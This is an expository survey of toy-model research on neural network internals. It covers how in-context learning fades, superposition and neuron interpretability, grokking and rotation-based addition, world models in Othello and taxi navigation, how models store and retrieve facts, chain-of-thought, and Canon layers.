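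The researchers summarized this in their own toy model, which extends the three-number example. In-context learning depends on the product abc and the hybrid on dbc. They share b and c, and a penalty discourages a and d from both being large. All four are vectors, and d takes more time to learn because it is longer. A constant gives in-context learning a slightly worse final loss. In simulations, abc approaches its target first and later collapses as d takes over, but it doesn't collapse if the constant is removed.

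This suggested a way to make in-context learning last. In the ordinary data, the matching image in the context is usually a different drawing of the same character, so the match is imprecise. When the researchers used the identical drawing, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network. It also showed no sign of decline in 12-layer networks, although fading is so slow in those networks that it was still incomplete in the comparison run.

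### When memorizing comes first

Sometimes memorizing comes first, as in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that, for a family of lookup tasks, if an attention-only transformer's weights start in a certain small part of the space of possible weights, the average gradient keeps them there. For a network with two layers and one head per layer, that part has 28 dimensions, of which only four matter much in training. Three make up an induction head, and the fourth lets the network predict a token's usual partner from memory.

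In their data, common tokens have a usual partner, while rare tokens never recur. The memory direction grows first, because it can reduce the loss without help from the others. It then answers many of the questions that would have trained the induction head, whose gradient shrinks to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v

of what it would otherwise be. Here f_r is the share of rare tokens, and f_v is the share of common tokens that appear with an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the induction head receives 19% of the gradient. Burstiness has the opposite effect. Showing the relevant pair twice roughly doubles the gradient, as long as the context contains many other pairs. These two formulas give a reason for the effects of rare items and burstiness that Chan and colleagues had measured.

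Musat and colleagues also trained a network that could move only in the four directions, and it learned in much the same way as the unrestricted one. They proved that a network stays in the small space once it is there, assuming fixed value matrices and perpendicular token vectors. They did not prove that an ordinary network will enter that space, but they observed this in experiments.

Their result is compatible with the fading in the image experiments. The strategy that is quicker to learn appears first, and in the image experiments that is in-context learning, because thousands of characters in varied drawings take a long time to memorize. In-context learning should also last in their task, because memorizing doesn't help with tokens that never recur.

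### Explanations without circuits

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain fading without looking inside the network. They describe its predictions as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing Bayes predictor, with weights that a rational learner might choose after seeing N batches of training data:

ln(memorizing weight / generalizing weight) = cN^(1−s)ΔL − ΔK.

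ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss. ΔK is the penalty for its greater complexity, which they estimate from how far a computer can compress the code and data for each predictor. Early in training N is small, the penalty dominates, and the network generalizes. Later, the advantage in loss outweighs it. The two weights are equal at

N = (ΔK/cΔL)^(1/(1−s)).

If s were 0.5, doubling ΔK would quadruple the time. More training tasks raise ΔK and shrink ΔL, so the time should grow faster than the number of tasks.

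The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs on three kinds of task once c, s and one constant inside ΔK were fitted to part of the data (for regression, the average R² was 0.97, where 1 is perfect). As predicted, the time to fading grew faster than the number of tasks, though the last two measurements departed from the formula's curve. The formula assumes the two predictors are already formed, so it doesn't explain the initial plateau.

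*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) reproduces fading on Raventós and colleagues' regression task with kernel machines, which can't form circuits because they only learn how to weight a fixed set of functions. A kernel machine learns simple terms first, including Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q), which gives one step of gradient descent and works for new tasks as well as old ones. With more data, the machine adds higher-degree terms, which pull its predictions towards the training tasks. In this account, the network generalizes to new tasks only because it hasn't finished learning to memorize the training tasks.

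The higher terms depend on how the training tasks differ from a normal distribution. Turnbull and Simon therefore trained 12-layer transformers on several pools of 256 tasks that differed mainly in kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. The transformer trained on an ordinary random pool memorized its tasks. Reducing the pool's excess kurtosis to 30% of its original value delayed memorization, and when the excess kurtosis was removed entirely, the transformer kept generalizing for the whole run.

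### Predictions that separate the explanations

The experiment with identical drawings supports the idea of rival strategies, but Wurgaft and colleagues' formula also predicts that in-context learning will last if copying from context is as accurate as memorizing, because ΔL is then zero. The transplanted second layers are better evidence for shared circuits, because a formula that compares only loss and complexity doesn't explain why in-context learning would be harder to learn when it is the only strategy that works.

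The effect of network size could also distinguish the two explanations, but the evidence conflicts. If the strategies compete for space, a wider network should keep in-context learning for longer, as the 2023 image experiments found. Wurgaft and colleagues instead found that wider networks memorized more, which they attribute to a smaller penalty for complexity. However, they widened the MLPs, while the image experiments widened the vectors passed between layers, and the tasks also differed. A fair test would vary both widths on the same task.

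Researchers also disagree about whether enough training tasks can prevent fading altogether. Gibson and colleagues estimated a storage limit above which a network should never memorize, and Raventós and colleagues' networks moved away from memorizing when they had enough tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw a slow drift towards memorizing even with many tasks, at least when the task was to estimate the mix of balls in an urn. The best evidence on this is how steeply the delay before fading grows as tasks are added.

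The kurtosis experiment is a problem for any explanation based only on the number of tasks, since every pool had 256 tasks and the same number of coefficients to store. But so far the experiment covers only linear regression, where the generalizing solution is a simple polynomial. It is not known whether copying a label from the context is an early approximation to memorizing in the same sense.

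## What do toy models show about features and algorithms inside networks?

Experiments on in-context learning mostly test whether an answer comes from the prompt or the weights. Researchers use other toy models to study how a network stores information and calculates with it.

### How features share dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a word is plural. Networks often seem to represent a feature as a direction in the space of their internal vectors. A space of m dimensions has only m perpendicular directions, so a network that gave every feature its own dimension could store only m features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a network can store more features by letting their directions overlap, although this causes some interference between them. They call this superposition.

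Their toy model has to squeeze a list of n feature values, x, into a shorter list of m numbers, h, and then recover it:

h = Wx, output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In sparse data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between the output and x. Without ReLU, the best network keeps only the m most important features.

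The smallest case has two equally important features and a single hidden number. The network can use that number to represent only one feature, or it can represent both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. With opposite directions, the input (1, 0) becomes h = 1, and the output is ReLU(1, −1) = (1, 0). The input (0, 1) becomes h = −1 and is also recovered. But (1, 1) becomes h = 0, and both features are lost.

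If each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, sharing a dimension gives an expected squared error of p²/3. Dropping one feature and always outputting its average gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.05, the error is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with dropping, about 19 times as much. If both features are always active, sharing gives the larger error, 0.33 compared with 0.08. Sparse features can therefore share a dimension with little error, because they are rarely active at the same time.

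With five equally important features, two hidden dimensions and p = 0.05, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours (72° apart) and −0.81 for the others (144° apart). With vectors of length 1 and no bias, the network would produce these values for features 1 to 5:

| Active features | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
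|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, ReLU removes the negative overlaps. The trained network also has a slightly negative bias, which reduces the positive overlaps, and slightly longer vectors to compensate for the bias. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the strongest output is for feature 2, which lies between them but isn't active. This mistake adds little to the average loss because two or more features are active together in only about 2% of inputs.

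Elhage and colleagues also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. For the pentagon, this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. In a larger network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at a few values such as 1/2 (opposite pairs), 2/3 (triangles) and 3/4 (tetrahedra). They suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model, and considered it very unclear which of their results would hold in real networks.

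### A possible origin of scaling laws

A language model's loss falls in a regular way as the model grows, roughly as a power of its size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, used almost the same toy model to explain why. If the network stores only the most common features, the loss comes from those it drops, so the benefit of extra width depends on how common the dropped features are. If it stores all of them, the loss comes from their overlaps. For ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the average squared overlap between different vectors is at least

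(ν − m)/(m(ν − 1)).

This is 3/8 for five vectors in two dimensions, which the pentagon achieves, and close to 1/m when there are many more vectors than dimensions. In that case, doubling the width halves the interference. The toy model's loss also fell as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues tested this on four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The squared overlaps between the tokens' vectors in the output matrix fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91. The overlaps are weak evidence for the theory, because random directions would also give 1/m. The loss exponent is more informative, but the wider models in these families usually have more layers too, so the researchers had to argue that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar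 rate to the loss from overlaps.

The toy model itself follows the 1/m rule only when it is wide enough. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it on 10,000 equally common features, with 50 active at a time on average. Narrow networks ignored some features completely, although no feature was more useful than another, and extra width lowered the loss only slowly. The width at which every feature gets represented grew roughly in proportion to

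E ln(n/E),

where E is the average number of active features. Nobody knows E or n for the concepts in a language model, so this formula can't yet predict which side of the transition a given model is on.

### Cleaner neurons than expected

Researchers had also used superposition to explain why single neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron is one unit inside an MLP, and its activation is a single number. Many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If networks pack features together in superposition, researchers have to separate the features before interpreting them. They typically use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the activations into individual features.

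Work from 2026 suggests that this step is less necessary than it seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as autoencoder features. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata treats these figures as rough, since they depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

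Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. With a changed architecture but the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore can't have been the main reason the original neurons mixed features.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, promoted the word "John" for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password cracking (for the program John the Ripper) and one about the Gospels (for the evangelist).

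These findings count against superposition as the usual cause of hard-to-interpret neurons. They do not contradict the toy model, because its hidden values are not neurons in this sense. The model applies ReLU only to its output, so nothing in it favors lining a feature up with a single entry of h. The closest equivalent of h in a transformer is the residual stream, where some overlap is unavoidable. A vocabulary can have more than 50,000 tokens, while the stream has at most a few thousand dimensions in the models Liu and colleagues studied. Neurons that each have one clear function can still write to overlapping directions in the stream.

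Counting poles separately also makes the neurons look cleaner. A neuron that represents one feature when its activation is positive and an unrelated feature when it is negative would count as two clean poles, even though two features in opposite directions are the simplest case of superposition in the toy model.

Readable neurons would not necessarily make a model easy to explain, since a prediction may depend on a great many of them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialized "expert" parts of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token when the same rise in loss is allowed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share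 needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts don't test whether 90% of poles have a single function, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do mix unrelated functions.

### Adding numbers by rotation

Toy models can also reveal a complete algorithm. The best-known example comes from research on grokking, in which a network generalizes long after it has memorized its training examples. Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022, in small networks that had to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. A common version of the task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

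Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. It places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at α = 270° and 5 is at β = 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and two identities give the position of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

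sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.

Here the cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network needs no separate step for passing 12, because a full turn returns to the same point on the circle.

To pick an answer, the network can score each candidate c, at angle γ, by cos(α + β − γ). The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but its neighbours, 1 and 3, get 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. A second circle, on which each hour is 150° instead of 30°, widens the gap. The right answer again gets 1, but its neighbours get −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other number. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to eight such circles, each with a different frequency, according to *Uncovering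 a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

Nanda and colleagues confirmed the algorithm by examining the weights and activations and by ablating particular frequencies. They could then see that the network first memorized the training examples, then gradually built the rotation circuit, and finally removed what it had memorized. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that accuracy on new sums jumped only during this removal because noise from the memorized answers had interfered with the circuit until then. So, unlike with an induction head, most of the circuit is already there before the jump.

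Some transformers learn an alternative to the rotation algorithm, which researchers call "Pizza", and changing the training settings can change which circuit develops. One-layer MLPs also use far more frequencies than one-layer transformers. Even a complete explanation of one small network may therefore not apply to another trained on the same task.

### Rotation in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent the numbers from 0 to 99 as a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so a language model has no obvious need for the circles.

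The circle with period 10 gives the last digit. In 37 + 48, the 7 is at 252° and the 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 540°, the same position as 180°, so the answer ends in 5. The line and the larger circle can then give the approximate size, which distinguishes 85 from 75 or 95.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with a wrong first number and then replaced that number's internal vector. Inserting the full vector of the right number raised the score of the right answer by 8.34. A vector rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. On three of their five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, a standard compression of the vectors worked better than the helix, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

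In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider this compelling evidence for the rotation method. The evidence is stronger for how the model represents numbers than for how it adds them, because a model that represents all numbers as helices would produce a helix for the sum by any method that worked. Nikankin and colleagues had argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, each implemented by particular neurons.

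### When to measure a grokking network

The final phase of grokking can continue long after the network has learned to generalize, so results can depend on when the network is measured. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, July 2026) studied effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a network's number vectors occupy, in MLPs trained on modular arithmetic. The effective rank at the moment of grokking was three to five times its eventual value. Two networks with slightly different limits on their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking. With further training, one stayed at about 42 and the other fell to about 12, so measuring only at grokking would have missed the main difference between them.

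In transformers, the early value was typically only 1.3 to 1.5 times too high. Part of the difference seems to come from LayerNorm, a common step that rescales a network's internal vectors. A transformer without LayerNorm had completed 87% of the fall in rank by the time it generalized. When Truong added LayerNorm and changed nothing else, this figure dropped to 25%. These results affect studies that use a single measurement at the transition to describe the finished circuit, but they don't cast doubt on the rotation algorithm.

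### From a game board to a street map

Some toy models have to track a changing situation that never appears directly in their data. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They used probes to recover from its internal vectors which squares were occupied and by which colour. When they edited those vectors to represent a different board position, the predicted moves changed to match, so the network had built a representation of the board and was using it to make predictions.

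A model of taxi routes, published by Vafa and colleagues in 2024 and re-examined in *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026), seemed to show the opposite. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on rides through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best model, trained on random walks, made legal turns 99% of the time. But when they drew a map from its routes, the result was a tangle of streets that do not exist. The model also failed much more often when the taxi was forced to make detours. They concluded that the model was far from recovering the real street map.

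For each intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the same model's internal vectors whenever the taxi was there, which gave a direction for that intersection. They could use these directions to identify the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the model uses the directions, they subtracted the one for the taxi's actual position and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and adding the direction of a random intersection worked only 8% of the time.

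The model also represents how the streets connect. When the researchers inserted the internal direction that represents an intersection and then gave the model a turn, the direction that grew most was the one for the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. A separate "compass" represents which way the destination lies. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

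Superposition explains how a model with such a map can still take illegal turns. Most of the variation among its 4,516 intersection directions fits into 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is only 48°, so the intersections interfere with one another. A strong signal for the true position outweighs this interference. When the signal weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active, much as feature 2 did in the pentagon, and the model may then make a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one.

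The signal weakens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. This is true of 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map. Most errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The model can also recover using its record of recent positions. Still, 8.5% of the test rides included an illegal turn.

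Beckmann and colleagues then reinforced the correct position after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the share of detour rides that reached their destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, and the repair works only if the experimenter knows where the taxi is.

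Their defence of the map applies only to models trained on random walks. Models trained on more direct routes did much worse:

| Training routes | Layers | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection recovered | Test rides without an illegal turn | Detour rides completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12 | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with noise | 48 | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
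| Random walks | 48 | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |

The two 48-layer networks have the same design, so the difference between them probably comes from their training routes. The conclusion that the models trained on direct routes lack an accurate map still looks right. A narrower network trained on random walks had a similarly accurate map but made errors a third as often, so reliable navigation depends on more than the map's quality.

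This is harder to check in language models, because the world their text describes has no complete list of positions and legal moves. But there is some evidence of a similar gap. Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues in which language models formed useful representations from their context but sometimes failed to use them when a task required it.

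## What do toy models show about facts and reasoning?

A network can store a fact without being able to use it. This is hard to study in an existing language model, because a model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have learned the answer from a biography or seen the same question in its training text. In the *Physics of Language Models* series, Allen-Zhu and co-authors avoid this problem by training models from scratch on invented facts and changing one property of the text at a time.

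### Storing a fact and retrieving it

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Each biography had one sentence per attribute, built from one of about 50 templates. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on everyone's biography and finetuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Then they asked it the same questions about the other half.

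When each person had only one biography, with the attributes always in the same order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times had the same problem. Varying the text solved it:

| Biographies of each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One wording, standard order | 9.7% |
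| One wording, one random order | 4.4% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer did little better than guessing until the word just before the employer's name, where it was almost always right. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and the university. A question contains only the person's name, so it lacks the other text that the model had linked to the employer. With five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text, so the model had linked them to the name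 itself.

Giving some people several varied biographies also helped the model retrieve facts about people who had only one. Mixing the questions into the training data from the start raised accuracy to 86.6% even with single biographies, but the model then learned the facts from the questions first and only later connected them with the biographies.

### Facts that work in one direction

Allen-Zhu and Li then tested what else a model can do with facts it retrieves reliably. They gave it all six attributes of a person and asked for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the training data included varied biographies and reverse questions about other people. It improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before the name. A model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so a biography that opens with the name doesn't train it to predict a name from a birth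 date.

GPT-4 had a similar weakness in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. It did better with the Bible because it could write down the verse number, subtract one and recall the verse with that number.

Writing down an intermediate step also helped the toy model answer questions that required a simple operation on a stored fact, such as whether a person's birth month was even, or which of two people had the higher-ranked major in an invented ranking of 100 majors.

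| Question | People in the finetuning data | Answering directly | Writing the fact first | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even month? | 10,000 | 75.9% | 94.2% | 50% |
| Even month? | 50,000 | 95.3% | 99.5% | 50% |
| Higher-ranked major? | 50,000 | 53.9% | 99.6% | 50.5% |

The model could already give almost everyone's birth month and major, so missing facts can't explain the low scores. Training on examples with written reasoning steps hardly helped when the model had to answer directly. The model could even fail to give someone's birth year after being trained on the full date, because the biographies gave the month and day first.

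### How many facts fit in a model

Invented facts have a known information content, so researchers can measure a model's storage capacity in bits. A birth date with 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 equally likely values contains log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits. The place of work adds no information because it follows from the employer. One person's attributes contain about 47 bits in total.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of many sizes could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the attributes of about 4 million people. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Reducing the precision of each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

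By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The comparison is much less certain than the measurement because it depends on a guess about how much knowledge ordinary sentences contain.

Junk text, which contains no useful facts, reduced how much the model learned. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the model stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 encounters with each fact as it did without junk. When every useful passage began with a special token, it stored half as much. The model was not told that the token marked useful passages, so it must have learned this from the data.

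### How a model learns facts

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, followed the learning process in a model with 44 million parameters, using similar biographies. They measured how well it predicted a person's attributes in sentences it had not seen about that person. Learning had three stages:

1. The model quickly learned how common each value was, such as how many people came from each city.
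2. Its loss stayed at that level for a while, as if it knew nothing about individuals. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
3. It gradually learned which attributes belonged to whom.

To find out what changed during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training and made the new network use attention weights from a fixed stage of an earlier run. With attention weights from after the plateau, the new network had no plateau. Weights from the first 500 or 1,000 steps worked worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the earlier network attended mostly to words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the name. The delay seems to come from learning where to attend, much as an induction head has to form before a network can copy from its context.

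Mentioning some people more often than others shortened the plateau, but the model then learned the rarely mentioned people more slowly. It worked better to start with a small group, so that the attention circuit formed quickly, and then switch to the whole population.

As soon as the model began to learn about individuals, it also began making confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in its training data. This caused trouble when the researchers finetuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, it lost much of what it knew about the old ones, before it had learned much about the new ones. Including old biographies in the finetuning data only partly prevented this. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a single MLP trained on a simpler memory task forgot in the same way, so the damage was probably in the MLPs. But transformers can also store facts outside MLPs, since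 Allen-Zhu and Li's models without MLPs also stored close to 2 bits per parameter.

### Using examples to select a stored fact

Some prompts require both in-context and in-weights learning. To continue "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," a model has to infer from the examples that the prompt is about countries and recall which country the Parthenon is in. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the facts is enough for a model to do this.

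The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on 256 subjects with eight types of attribute. Each training sequence described one subject, with filler tokens between the subject and each attribute. The filler followed a different Markov chain for each type of attribute, so it signalled the type, as "is located in" signals a place. The network learned the facts, but when the researchers removed the filler and gave it only pairs like those in the landmark example, its accuracy was close to zero.

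Finetuning on such pairs for half of the subjects also made the network succeed on the other half. It had already learned their attributes, so finetuning taught it a new way to select them. Finetuning worked even when the examples still contained one to five filler tokens. These were too few to identify the type of attribute reliably, so the network had to infer it from the other attributes in the prompt.

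This shows that learning the facts is not enough, even when the prompt makes the relation obvious to a human reader. It doesn't show that large language models need a separate finetuning stage to learn the skill. The toy network's first round of training included no examples with several subjects side by side, whereas ordinary text contains plenty of lists and tables.

### Why intermediate steps help

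Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before an answer, gives the model no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) propose in *Why think step by step?* that it helps because training text is local, meaning that it mostly mentions closely related things together. A page about France names its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages link France directly to Paris's climate. A model can connect France to that climate by writing "Paris" first.

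A chain of three variables shows the effect. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1. A influences B, B influences C, and the training data show A with B and B with C, but never A with C. A is 1 half the time, and the other probabilities are:

| If | Probability that |
|---|---|
| A = 1 | B = 1 is 90% |
| A = 0 | B = 1 is 10% |
| B = 1 | C = 1 is 80% |
| B = 0 | C = 1 is 10% |

If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73%. A model that has never seen A and C together tends to predict the overall rate at which C is 1, which is 45%. If it generates a value for B first, it can use the relations it knows between A and B and between B and C. Each attempt gives an estimate of 80% or 10%, depending on the value of B, but the average over many attempts approaches 73%.

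Prystawski and colleagues proved that, for an idealized learner, intermediate steps reduce this kind of error on chains of any length. They then trained transformers on data from networks of 100 variables. Each training example showed a small neighbourhood of related variables, and the two variables in each of 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together.

On those pairs, the transformers were much more accurate when they generated other variables first. They did about as well with variables they selected themselves as with the ideal ones supplied by the researchers. Irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from producing more tokens. The transformers needed no intermediate steps for pairs that had often appeared together in training.

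Two control experiments support the explanation. When each training example contained nearly all the variables, intermediate steps made little difference. When the examples grouped variables that had little influence on one another, the transformers didn't learn reliable relations to combine. Local data also made training more efficient. A transformer that was trained on nearly all the variables at once, including the test pairs, and answered directly needed over three times as much training to match the accuracy of one that was trained on local data and used intermediate steps.

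This gives one sufficient reason for chain-of-thought to help in a setting with simple variables. It doesn't cover prompts that include worked examples, and researchers still dispute how much of the chain-of-thought in large models is genuine reasoning and how much is a "mirage", the term used in another toy study.

### Canon layers and reasoning without written steps

A model also has to do some reasoning internally, between reading a question and producing the first token of its answer. Allen-Zhu designed five artificial tasks to compare how quickly different networks learn such skills:

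- **Depo** tests depth. The prompt lists links in random order, such as D→A, B→D and A→C, and asks where a given number of steps leads. Three steps from B lead to C.
- **Brevo** tests breadth. The model has to list everything that an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- **Capo** measures how many bits of biography the model stores per parameter after 100 encounters with each person.
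- **Mano** asks for the result of nested arithmetic modulo 23, so the model has to recall several memorized results and combine them.
- **Lano** tests whether the model can learn the rules of an artificial grammar from ambiguous sequences.

Experiments on these tasks led to Canon layers, whose mixing of neighbouring tokens follows this formula:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃.

Here hₜ is the vector at position t, the w's are learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each transformer layer can have up to four Canon layers, placed before and inside the attention and the MLP. Canon layers resemble the smeared keys that let Olsson and colleagues' one-layer networks learn in context, but they mix whole vectors and include positions further back.

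The largest gain was in depth. After training on Depo questions with up to eight steps, an ordinary 12-layer transformer was almost always wrong at four steps, while one with Canon layers was right more than half the time at eight. In a harder version, where each name took five to seven tokens, the ordinary transformer failed completely, while the one with Canon layers was highly accurate even at 16 steps. Allen-Zhu reports that depth increased two- to fourfold overall. Breadth and the length of arithmetic the model could handle improved by about 30%, and storage capacity by 10–15%.

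A Canon layer can replace the first head in an induction circuit, but that saves at most one attention layer, which is not enough to explain a gain of this size. Adding Canon layers to only the first transformer layer also gave just a small part of the benefit. In some runs, Canon layers sped up learning only for questions that took more than one step.

Allen-Zhu concludes that Canon layers help a network learn longer chains by building on shorter ones. To support a longer chain, the network has to adjust what it computes at earlier tokens as well as in lower layers, and Canon layers give the training signal a direct route to those tokens. The learning curves support the claim that the network learns longer chains faster with Canon layers, but they are less direct evidence for this explanation. Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary transformer could catch up with enough training.

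### Testing Canon layers on real text

Allen-Zhu's large runs on real text confirmed that Canon layers help. The runs included 16 transformers with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, half of them with Canon layers. The table below gives their MMLU scores, and the last column shows how much less text the Canon models needed to match the final score of the ordinary ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Without Canon | With Canon | Tokens saved |
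|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1 trillion | 44.5 | 47.0 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion | 2 trillion | 45.5 | 46.8 | 37% |
| 3 billion | 1 trillion | 53.2 | 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | 60.6 | 62.4 | 28% |

At each size and training length, even the worst Canon run averaged higher on 13 standard benchmarks than the best ordinary run. The Canon models also used a reduced form of position encoding, so the gain comes from the two changes together.

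The toy tasks also correctly predicted results for linear models, which compress the context into a memory of fixed size. With Canon layers, the simplest linear design almost matched a more elaborate one on the benchmark average. But linear models were poor at finding information in their context. When five people's birth years were scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters recalled the requested year 68.2% of the time, compared with more than 97% for both transformers of that size.

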